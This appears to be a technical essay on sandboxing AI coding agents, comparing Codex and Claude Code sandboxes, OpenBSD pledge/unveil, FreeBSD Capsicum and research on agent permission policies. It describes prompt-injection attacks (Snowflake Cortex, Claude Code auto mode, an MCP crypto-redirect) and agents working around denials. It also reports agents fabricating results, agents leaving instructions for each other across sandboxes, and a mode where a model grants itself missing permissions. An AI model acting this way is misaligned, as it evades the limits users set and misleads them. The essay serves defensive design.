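Windows had no ready-made mechanism that suited Codex. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the options OpenAI considered. One was AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, which grants an app a set of capabilities. Wiesen called it "the wrong shape for the problem" because it is meant for apps whose needs are known in advance, while Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and any other program the model calls.

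Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, so Codex could not have worked directly on the user's files with the user's tools. It is also missing from the Home edition of Windows.

The third option was integrity levels, which stop a less trusted process from writing to more trusted files. OpenAI would have had to mark the project as low integrity, which would have let any low-integrity process on the computer write to it. Google accepted this for Gemini CLI. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the marks also stay on the files after the session ends, and users have to remove them by hand.

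OpenAI built its own sandbox instead. In the first version, Codex ran each command under a restricted token, a Windows object that records a process's identity and privileges. A write succeeded only if both the user and a sandbox identity had permission. This worked for files, but blocking the network properly required administrator rights, which OpenAI wanted to avoid. The first version therefore set environment variables that told programs to send network traffic to a dead address, but any program that opened its own socket could ignore them.

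The current version of Codex's Windows sandbox requests administrator rights during setup. It creates two local user accounts and has the Windows firewall block all outgoing traffic from one of them. Codex runs commands under that account when they aren't allowed to use the network. These commands still have a restricted token, which limits where they can write.

### Codex and Claude Code on the BSDs

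OpenBSD packages Codex for two processor types. OpenBSD Handbook's *codex-0.121.0* lists version 0.121.0, from a release, and openports.pl's *The devel/codex port* lists the newer 0.154.0. The port's readme explains how to connect Codex to a local model, but not how to sandbox it. The readme also warns that Codex initially uses 256 megabytes per agent thread and may open many files.

OpenAI accepted changes to Codex for OpenBSD and FreeBSD in November 2025. According to a copy of the commit message in *Agent IDE*, a project derived from Codex, the changes fixed build errors that features meant for Linux had caused on both systems. They also made Codex turn off core dumps, which could write secrets from its memory to disk, and clear environment variables that start with "LD_", which can load someone else's code into a program. They did not change Codex's sandbox settings.

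Codex therefore probably runs its commands on both systems without a kernel sandbox of its own, unless a port's patches add one. This would explain why the FreeBSD user who ran Codex in a jail had to supply all the isolation.

Claude Code is harder to run on FreeBSD. In the forum thread *Folks*, a user posted Claude's diagnosis that every shell command hung because the package included the search tool ripgrep for macOS, Linux and Windows but not for FreeBSD. Another participant noted that Bun, the JavaScript runtime behind newer versions, didn't support the BSDs. A third wrote a script to run the Linux version under FreeBSD's Linux emulation. In *on running coding agents in freebsd specially inside jails*, a newcomer couldn't install Node.js and gave up for the time being after an hour.

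FreeBSD's ports collection has since made this easier. FreshPorts' *claude-code* lists version 2.1.261. FreshPorts' *claude-code-legacy* lists an older version that runs on Node and uses FreeBSD's own ripgrep, which fits the forum diagnosis.

Anthropic's sandbox supports only macOS, Linux and WSL2. On other systems, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, even if the user has enabled sandboxing. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes it exit instead. Harn's OpenBSD backend has a similar problem and lacks a working setting to prevent it. The Linux version of Claude Code probably can't start its sandbox under emulation either, because bubblewrap needs Linux namespaces.

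### Why the vendors use neither pledge nor Capsicum

Neither Wiesen nor Betts and colleagues mention pledge or Capsicum, so most explanations for their absence from mainstream coding agents are inferences. The simplest explanation, which is documented, is that macOS, Windows and the standard Linux kernel don't have these calls, and vendors do most of their work for those systems. This doesn't explain why Codex leaves pledge unused on OpenBSD.

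Vendors probably don't use these mechanisms on the BSDs mainly because few users would benefit, although they don't say so. OpenAI built a complicated sandbox for Windows, with a setup program, a separate launcher and two user accounts, because its Windows users had only poor options. BSD users had no sandbox at all, and for them OpenAI accepted build fixes and some general hardening.

The lapse of limits at execve is a weaker explanation for why mainstream agents don't use these mechanisms. Vendors do document that they need child programs to inherit the sandbox's limits. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs such as git, package managers and test runners stay within Codex's limits. pledge can meet this requirement only with execpromises. unveil is a more serious obstacle, because a vendor would have to rely on inheritance that OpenBSD's manual page contradicts. But no vendor has given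 lapsing limits as a reason, and the explanation can't apply to Capsicum, because child programs always inherit its capability mode.

The evidence is mostly against the inference that coding agents avoid pledge because JavaScript runtimes need broad promises such as "prot_exec". Gemini CLI is a TypeScript program that runs on Node, according to Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI*, and Claude Code is JavaScript too. But Agent Safehouse found that Codex is written mainly in Rust, and it doesn't use pledge either. Chromium's renderers also run JavaScript under just seven promises. A harness would need many promises in any language because it has to read files, use the network and start programs. The harness's language also hardly matters because the vendors' sandboxes restrict the commands.

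The need for a general shell is the best-documented reason, though only for other mechanisms. Wiesen rejected AppContainer because of it. Betts and colleagues chose WSL2 on Windows because most native mechanisms were designed for browsers and don't support general developer tools. The same objection applies strongly to Capsicum, under which an unmodified compiler can't open its header files by name. It applies less to pledge, since a launcher can grant a shell and its commands a broad set of promises and still withhold network access.

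The remaining explanation, inferred from the history of the ports, is that no vendor maintains the necessary patches. FreeBSD's Codex port once carried its own 70-line patch for process hardening. The update from version 0.58.0 to 0.63.0 deleted it, probably because OpenAI had just accepted equivalent code. OpenAI is evidently willing to take BSD code from outside, so someone could offer it a pledge backend. That person would have to keep up with changes to Codex, whose Linux sandbox switched from Landlock to bubblewrap within two months. Chromium's BSD patches depend heavily on one person doing this kind of maintenance.

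Claude Code isn't open source, but Anthropic publishes the package that contains its sandbox. An outside developer could therefore add OpenBSD support to the package, though Anthropic would have to accept the change and enable it in Claude Code.

### Capsicum and pledge on Linux

David Drysdale, an engineer at Google, tried to bring Capsicum to Linux. In 2014 he sent the kernel's mailing list patches that added rights to file descriptors. The patches had to add rights checks in the many places where the kernel turns a descriptor number into an open file. Linux did not adopt the framework, likely because the change was so broad and seccomp filters already covered part of the need.

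Linux did adopt some of the supporting pieces. Version 3.19 added Drysdale's execveat call, which can run a program from a file descriptor. Since version 5.6, the openat2 call has had an option that keeps a path lookup beneath a given directory, as capability mode does. But a program has to choose this option on each call, and a seccomp filter can't enforce it because the option is in memory that the filter can't read. A developer can therefore write a program in Capsicum's style on Linux, but can't combine these pieces into full capability mode.

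pledge was easier to reproduce because its promises are groups of system calls. justine's version translates them into a seccomp filter and uses Landlock to imitate unveil. It works outside the kernel, as Cook had predicted in 2015, so Linux's developers had no need to add a pledge call. Since seccomp filters survive execve, it can also serve as a launcher for unmodified programs.

The Linux copy of pledge is inexact. It lacks the contract between the C library and the kernel that djm considered the important part of pledge. In *porting linux pledge to go*, Unangst made the copy available to Go programs and expected the result to work on OpenBSD, "mostly work on Linux" and do nothing elsewhere.

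### Sandboxing was rare before coding agents

Agents are not unusual in leaving these mechanisms out. Alhindi and Hallett collected their data between April and August 2023, before any of the agent sandboxes described here existed. Their survey of packages found few direct users of any sandbox on any of the four systems:

| System | Packages that call a sandbox directly | Packages that depend on one that does |
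|---|---|---|
| Debian | 406 of 59,893 (0.68%) | 17% |
| Fedora | 396 of 63,706 (0.62%) | 37% |
| OpenBSD | 114 of 7,700 (1.48%) | 25% |
| FreeBSD | 43 of 30,763 (0.14%) | 45% |

Even the direct figures are partly inflated, since Debian's 406 packages include 97 versions of Firefox, many of which differ only in language. The right-hand column is a weak measure of protection, because a program counts as dependent if it only uses a sandboxed SSH client for one task.

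The search also missed some sandboxes. It covered only C and C++ source files and shell scripts, so it would not have found a direct call in a Rust program like Codex. It also left out the base systems, where the difference between the BSDs is much larger. Just after a clean installation booted, 33 of OpenBSD's 36 processes used pledge or unveil, while 3 of FreeBSD's 47 used Capsicum.

To explain the rarity, Alhindi and Hallett point to the need to understand everything a program does and sometimes to divide it into separate processes. When Polo sandboxed the server gmid on several systems, the scripts it runs had to move into another process, because they would have inherited the server's seccomp or Capsicum restrictions. With pledge, Polo could restrict both processes, since the scripts started without the limits. The amount of code doesn't explain the rarity. gmid needed 549 lines for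 seccomp, 96 for pledge and unveil, and only 28 for Capsicum, yet Capsicum was the least used of these in proportion to the number of packages.

Landlock was even rarer. In 2023 the search found it only in test code and a sample program, and no package used it to build a sandbox. By November 2025 Codex was using it to confine the commands a model ran.

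## Self-imposed limits compared with imposed profiles for agent tools

On Linux, Codex's Landlock launcher restricted the process that called it, just as pledge does in cat. But OpenBSD's developers chose cat's limits for a short program they maintain themselves, whereas OpenAI chose Codex's limits for whatever command the model might request. Agent tools range between these extremes, so neither approach suits all of them.

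| Question | A file search | A shell |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write a tight policy? | Its author, who knows every operation it performs | Whoever knows the task, usually the user or the harness |
| Who can apply it? | The tool or a launcher | A launcher |
| When can it take effect? | After the tool has opened what it needs | Before each command starts |
| Do child programs have to inherit it? | No, because it starts none | Yes, because they do the work |

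Harn's OpenBSD backend has a reasonable policy for the agent's commands, but the policy lapses at execve. Whether a limit survives execve depends on the mechanism, not on who applies it. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) describes limits that an ordinary application applies to itself, at a moment it chooses and without an administrator's help. In a test, the text editor vi could still open a shell, but Landlock continued to restrict the shell's commands.

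### What authors know about their tools

The argument for letting tools restrict themselves is that a tool's own limit should be tighter than any profile a launcher could apply. This depends on the author knowing what the tool needs, and on the tool being able to give up access between phases of its work and set a different limit for each call.

OpenBSD's slides on unveil list several sources of the file names a program uses, including the C library, the program itself, its configuration and its command-line arguments. The program's author can predict what the library and the program will open, but only the user knows which project the tool should search on a given day.

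*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) splits the policy for an MCP server between a manifest and the user's approval. The manifest, modelled on Android's app permissions, comes with the server and lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the server runs, the user approves the details, such as which directory or address. A container enforces the resulting policy from outside, without changes to the server's code.

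Bühler and colleagues tested whether such manifests can be accurate by having language models write them from the source code of 296 popular servers. According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing connections, 79.6% read environment variables and 74.1% read files. The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, about three quarters of whom didn't reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on the 21 developers who gave a verdict, 17 of whom accepted the manifest unchanged.

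The researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The generated manifests matched these on 787 of 816 decisions (96.5%). That figure somewhat overstates how good the generated manifests are, because most of the possible permissions are rare and leaving them out is usually correct. Twenty of the 48 generated manifests differed from the handwritten version on at least one decision.

The developers' corrections support the premise that authors know best what access their software needs. One pointed out that a server needed only particular environment variables, not all of them. Another removed a server's permission to read files because it only contacted an online service.

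However, an author who knows what a tool needs may still not restrict it. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), each MCP server has to define and enforce its own authorization, and some perform no checks. Alhindi and Hallett likewise found that few packages of any kind call a sandbox directly.

The people who write a shell can't know what access it will need, because they can't predict which commands a model will run in it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has no "developer" who could set its access policy, only a user who describes a task and may know little about security.

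### Dropping access between phases

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives an example of access that should end partway through a task. In a JavaScript project, `npm install` needs network access and write access to the `node_modules` directory. The tests that follow should have neither. A fixed profile would have to allow both for the whole task.

The harness can solve this by running the two commands under separate profiles. Sandlock, a Linux sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp, can also handle a single command that does both jobs. A supervisor process outside the sandbox watches for the execve call that starts the test runner, then removes network access. But Wang and Zheng warn that hostile code can rename a program, so the supervisor can't rely on program names as a security boundary. A malicious install script might keep its network access by never starting a program the supervisor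 recognizes.

AgentBound's container makes a simpler change. It installs the server's package, looks up the addresses the user has approved, and then blocks all others. So an imposed profile can also tighten after start-up, if the change is visible from outside.

Changes in the access a single process needs are harder to detect from outside. Chromium's renderer loads its fonts before it gives up access to the file system, and tcpdump opens its capture device before it parses packets. A supervisor could monitor the system calls, but it couldn't tell for certain when setup was complete. The program's author can put the restricting call immediately after setup.

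A permanent limit suits a tool that handles one call and exits, but not an MCP server that runs for the whole session. Wang and Zheng suggest that such a server confine each call in a separate child process. This adds little delay, since Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start-up, while a model call takes 0.1 to 10 seconds.

### A different limit for each call

A tool can read its arguments before restricting itself, as nc does. But the harness has the same arguments, because it passes them to the tool, and it can also give different tools different limits. Zed, for example, restricts the terminal's network access, protects Git's files from the terminal, and restricts its fetch tool to certain hosts. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, the model names the hosts a command needs, and a classifier reviews them along with the command.

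A more serious problem is that the model supplies the arguments that determine the limit. Suppose a file search tool unveils whichever directory the model passes to it. If a prompt injection causes the model to search ~/.ssh, the tool will unveil only ~/.ssh, so the limit will be as narrow as possible but give no protection. The tool needs an outer boundary that the model can't change, such as the project directory Ana chose when she started the session.

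Several research systems derive that boundary from the user's task. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a policy from the user's prompt and the tools' documentation just before the agent starts. This model never reads repository files or web pages, so text planted in them can't influence the policy. But the model has to anticipate information the agent hasn't found yet.

*Progent* (2025) has a model revise the policy as the agent gathers information, but acknowledges that this information may be untrustworthy. A malicious tool result could therefore influence the policy as well as the agent.

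*Trident* (2026) offers a compromise. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, but only an email names the payee. An administrator has already written a payment template that sets a maximum amount and restricts where the payee's name may come from. The model that prepares the policy can select this template and lower the maximum to, say, $2,500, but it can't write a new template or widen an existing one. The payee's name can still come from the email, within limits that the email can't change.

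A policy also needs checking before use. *ActGov* (2026) lets a model draft policies but deploys them only after a solver has proved that they preserve a fixed set of security rules. In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), people corrected a model's drafts instead. The resulting 45 rules for 43 customer-service tools took 583 lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The rules can use information that isn't available to the kernel, such as whether a customer has confirmed a refund.

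Sankar and colleagues tested the rules on five Qwen models. Without the rules, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect; with them, they made none. In a separate test of prompt injection, the policy allowed the agent to read a customer's own records but not to change anything. This reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because many tasks required changes. It stayed at about 75% in the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes.

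### Three tools restricted both ways

The settings below are untested illustrations, and real tools would probably need a few additions. The file search looks for text in Ana's project. The fetcher downloads one package from registry.example. The shell runs the project's tests after another command has installed its packages.

| Tool | pledge and unveil in the tool | Capsicum descriptors | Imposed profile |
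|---|---|---|---|
| File search | Unveil the project (r); pledge "stdio rpath" | The project directory with CAP_LOOKUP, CAP_READ, CAP_SEEK and CAP_FSTAT; output with CAP_WRITE | Read the project and system libraries; no writing, network or new programs |
| Registry fetcher | Unveil the certificate file (r) and the download directory (wc); finish with pledge "stdio" | A connected socket with CAP_READ and CAP_WRITE; one output file with CAP_WRITE | Read certificates and system libraries; write to the download directory; connect only to registry.example |
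| Shell for tests | Pledge "stdio rpath wpath cpath fattr tty proc exec", which the tests don't inherit | No practical set, because the shell can't start commands by path | Write to the project and /tmp, but not .git or node_modules; read and run programs in /usr and /bin; no network |

For the file search, the two approaches give nearly the same protection. If a malicious source file exploits a bug in the search code, the attacker can read other files in the project but can't reach Ana's SSH key or open a socket. The imposed profile also has to expose the system libraries, which contain few secrets. Under either approach, a password file inside the project stays readable unless the user excludes it separately.

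The fetcher gains more from restricting itself. In outline, it would work like this:

```
unveil("/etc/ssl/cert.pem", "r")
unveil("/home/ana/downloads", "wc")
pledge("stdio rpath wpath cpath inet dns", NULL)

load the certificates
connect to registry.example
create the output file

pledge("stdio", NULL)
download and save the package
```

The "inet" promise can't limit the fetcher to one registry, but the fetcher needs it only until it has connected. After the second pledge call, the fetcher can still use that connection and write to the output file, but it can't open new connections or files. If a malicious response then exploits a bug in the fetcher, the attacker can send data only to the registry. Unpacking the archive would require creating many files, so a separate process without network access should do it.

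This design breaks if the registry redirects the download to another server or drops the connection. An imposed profile that uses a proxy can allow a second named host or a new connection. Sandlock's proxy can also permit downloads from a host while refusing uploads, which would stop a hijacked fetcher from publishing a package. To filter encrypted connections this way, the fetcher would have to trust the sandbox's certificate.

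The shell needs the imposed profile because its own pledge would not cover the compiler or tests it runs. Ana could enforce much of that profile on OpenBSD with a launcher that sets execpromises and unveils node_modules as "rx" inside the writable project. The profile would still let harmful tests change the project's source code, since tests may have to write there.

### Four threats to separate

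Whether a limit helps depends on what has gone wrong:

| Threat | A limit the tool sets | A limit imposed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in an honest tool | Often the tightest protection | Good protection, but usually broader access |
| A misled model makes a harmful request that is permitted | Little protection | Little, unless the policy takes the task into account |
| A dishonest tool | None | Protects everything outside the profile |
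| Code the agent has just written | None to rely on | Protects everything outside the profile |

A self-imposed limit protects against a bug in a non-malicious tool because the tool gives up access before it reads malicious input. It doesn't stop a misled model from using a working tool for something the tool is supposed to do, such as deleting a file in the user's project.

Restricting each tool separately doesn't solve this problem, because the model carries information between tools. Ana's file search can't open a socket and her fetcher can't read the project, but the model can find a password with the file search and put it in the name of the next package it requests. If the attacker can see the registry's logs, the password has leaked even though both tools stayed within their limits.

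Sandlock lets developers divide a task into stages with different limits, so the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that a hijacked stage can still influence later ones through the data it passes on. Sankar and colleagues found that, with a guard checking tool calls, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's written answer still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes, compared with 41.0% without it.

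Self-imposed limits don't protect against a malicious tool, because its author can leave out the call to pledge, request every promise the tool could use, or have it steal the SSH key before calling pledge. A trusted launcher has to set a limit first. The tool can then narrow its access further but can't exceed what the launcher allowed.

Bühler and colleagues showed the value of an outside limit with a server built to steal SSH keys. Without restrictions, the server read a key and sent it away. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With its file access restricted too, it couldn't read the key. Their container also stopped a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address.

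The container stopped nine attacks, but not attacks that stayed within the permissions. One server's tool description contained an instruction for the model to send cryptocurrency transfers through a different address. The server did nothing forbidden, and the model made the transfers with another tool in a permitted way.

A manifest can also become outdated. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since the user approved it, and describes an attacker who alters a file-reading tool weeks after a security team has reviewed it. An outside limit still applies to the altered tool, so it can't read ~/.ssh if the original permissions didn't cover that directory.

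Other proposals would strengthen the declaration itself. *ETDI* (2025) adds permission scopes to tool definitions and has a separate policy engine check each call. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example of a manifest with a publisher's signature and an expiry time. Something outside the server still has to enforce a signed manifest, because the signature can show who wrote it and whether anyone has altered it, but not that the server will obey it.

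Code written by an agent should count as untrusted even if the agent itself is not malicious. The agent may have copied a malicious example or followed instructions injected into a README. It could add a pledge call to the program, but the same injected instructions could cause it to leave the call out. The harness therefore has to set the limit before it runs the program.

### What the model sees when a limit stops it

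A person who knows about a sandbox can often guess why a program failed. A model usually has only the program's output, which differs from one mechanism to another:

| Limit | What happens | What the model may see |
|---|---|---|
| pledge | The kernel kills the process | A crash, often with no explanation |
| unveil, hidden path | The call fails with ENOENT | "No such file or directory" |
| unveil, visible path but wrong permission | The call fails with EACCES | "Permission denied" |
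| Capsicum, opening a file by path | The call fails with ECAPMODE | "Not permitted in capability mode" |
| Filtering proxy | The proxy rejects the request | An HTTP 403 error |

Capsicum's error message is the clearest, as long as the program prints it. A killed process looks like a bug, so an agent might waste time trying to fix the program. A hidden file is the most misleading, because the agent may conclude the file doesn't exist and create a replacement. Killing a process also deters an agent less than it deters an attacker inside that process, because the agent can start another command.

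The available experiments used Linux restrictions, policy checkers and deliberately broken tools, so they provide only indirect evidence about pledge, unveil and Capsicum. In the closest one, *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks without telling the agents about the limits. The strictest policy allowed connections only to a fixed list of domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator privileges.

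Every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more under this policy, with success falling by up to 18.3 percentage points and cost rising by up to 167.3%. Some tasks were impossible under the policy, but average success also fell, from 72.5% to 65.1%, on the 82 that Davidovich and colleagues had shown to be possible.

The agents seldom gave up. Early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks and attributed the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source. Agents also persist without a sandbox. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that only 18% of failed runs by command-line agents ended soon after recovery became impossible.

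The number of denials also varied with the kind of limit. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit the privilege limit. This may be because an agent that can't reach one server can try many others, but has few ways to become an administrator. The error messages also differed, so they could be the reason instead.

More informative refusals help somewhat. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the more detailed denial, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that the agent later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. The agent still didn't properly complete most denied actions, though some should never have succeeded. All the models came from the Qwen family, and none of the tasks involved coding.

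The error message may have to name the remedy as well as the cause. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), agents that lacked a permission never recovered when the message gave only the cause. "Please re-authorize to continue" raised recovery to 28%, and naming the login tool raised it to 53%. An incorrect instruction left it at zero. Cursor's experience is consistent with this. Betts and colleagues also changed the shell tool's description so that the model knew about the restrictions before it ran a command.

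*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites research on database queries in which raw errors helped agents about as much as more specific feedback. But a database error often already describes the mistake, while "No such file or directory" doesn't show that unveil blocked the access.

Failures that produce no error are more dangerous. In 1,920 trials with six models, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible but wrong value. A sandbox can cause such a failure if a program can't open its configuration file and silently uses default settings. OpenBSD's iked had a similar bug until pledge started killing the process when it made the forbidden attempt, which is an argument for doing so.

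Agents can also make up results. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that they did so confidently in between 6% and 26% of runs with a broken tool. This usually began when the agent accepted faulty data without noticing the problem. For Ana, an invented test result would be worse than an obvious crash.

The harness can reduce the confusion by explaining the failure. On OpenBSD, if the administrator has turned on process accounting, lastcomm marks processes that pledge killed or that unveil kept from a file, according to its manual page. The harness could add this information to the output. The marks don't identify the missing promise or path, so the harness would still have to infer the remedy.

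The harness must also specify who may lift the limit. *AC4A* (2026) treats denials as a normal part of an agent's work and offers several responses. The safest settings leave permissions to the user, while a mode called "YOLO" has a language model create the missing permissions and retry until the action succeeds. *AC4A* warns that prompt injection could manipulate that model, in which case the limit would no longer protect anything.

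### The case for imposed profiles

An imposed profile puts the rules in one place. Ana's employer can check which directories and hosts her agent can reach without reading every tool's source code, and doesn't have to repeat the review whenever a tool changes. If each tool restricts itself, an auditor has to find every call to pledge or cap_enter and check what the program does before each call.

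The tools don't have to change either. Wang and Zheng ran Python, make, Node and the test runner pytest unmodified in Sandlock after granting access to the necessary temporary directories. By contrast, val ran into repeated library problems when trying to put Firefox into capability mode. A harness has to support whatever tools a project already uses, so this advantage may be decisive for most developers.

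The profile's most important advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular command. *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on Snowflake's Cortex agent, which ran cat commands without asking the user. An injected instruction used shell syntax to make a cat command download and run malware. Willison distrusts lists of supposedly safe commands and prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process can do.

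Model-based checks have a similar weakness. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode and said it worked 80% of the time. Claude unpacked an archive and ran Python code that looked harmless, but a standard import loaded a malicious file from the archive. In some runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A kernel profile would have applied the same limits to the malware however harmless the Python code looked.

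In November 2026, Willison released servers for running an agent's code inside a sandbox while the agent itself stays outside. A proxy controls which hosts the code can contact and can add credentials to its requests, so the code can use an online service without holding the credentials itself. Neither pledge nor a list of readable paths can provide this.

An imposed profile can still allow too much. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents that ran in separate sandboxes but left instructions for each other in a shared package cache. Each sandbox worked as intended, but its profile included a directory that other agents could write to. If Ana runs several agents, their profiles should not share a writable download directory.

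### Combining the two

A harness can impose an outer limit and let each tool add a narrower one. For Ana's file search, the outer limit could allow reading and writing in the project but no network access. The tool could then restrict itself to reading one subdirectory. The outer limit protects the SSH key even if the tool is malicious, and the tool's own limit protects the rest of the project if the tool is merely buggy.

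Sandlock can restrict each command before it starts, and a program can also use Sandlock's Landlock rules to restrict itself. A harness could apply these rules to itself after start-up, but every tool it started later would inherit them, so it would have to keep any access that one of its tools might need. Sandlock's supervisor, which makes decisions during a run, is available only for child processes because it has to run outside the sandbox.

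On FreeBSD, a jail can set the outer limit, and tools adapted for capability mode can enter that mode inside the jail. On OpenBSD, the launcher and the tool can each apply pledge limits if the launcher's execpromises cover the promises the tool will request, or include "error".

unveil can't be layered in this way, because the tool can't add a narrower list of paths once the launcher has locked its own. *UNVEILRO(1)* therefore advises against using that wrapper for programs that already call unveil or pledge. Leaving the list unlocked would be worse, because a dishonest tool could unveil ~/.ssh.

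A launcher might get around this by setting the outer limit with chroot, separate accounts and a firewall, as in the arrangement with 198 agents on one machine, but leaving unveil to the tools. The launcher would still need root privileges.

Layers can also conflict on Linux. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands fail with "Operation not permitted" when bubblewrap can't start inside a container. The model could easily misread this error as a problem with the command and keep looking for another way to run it.
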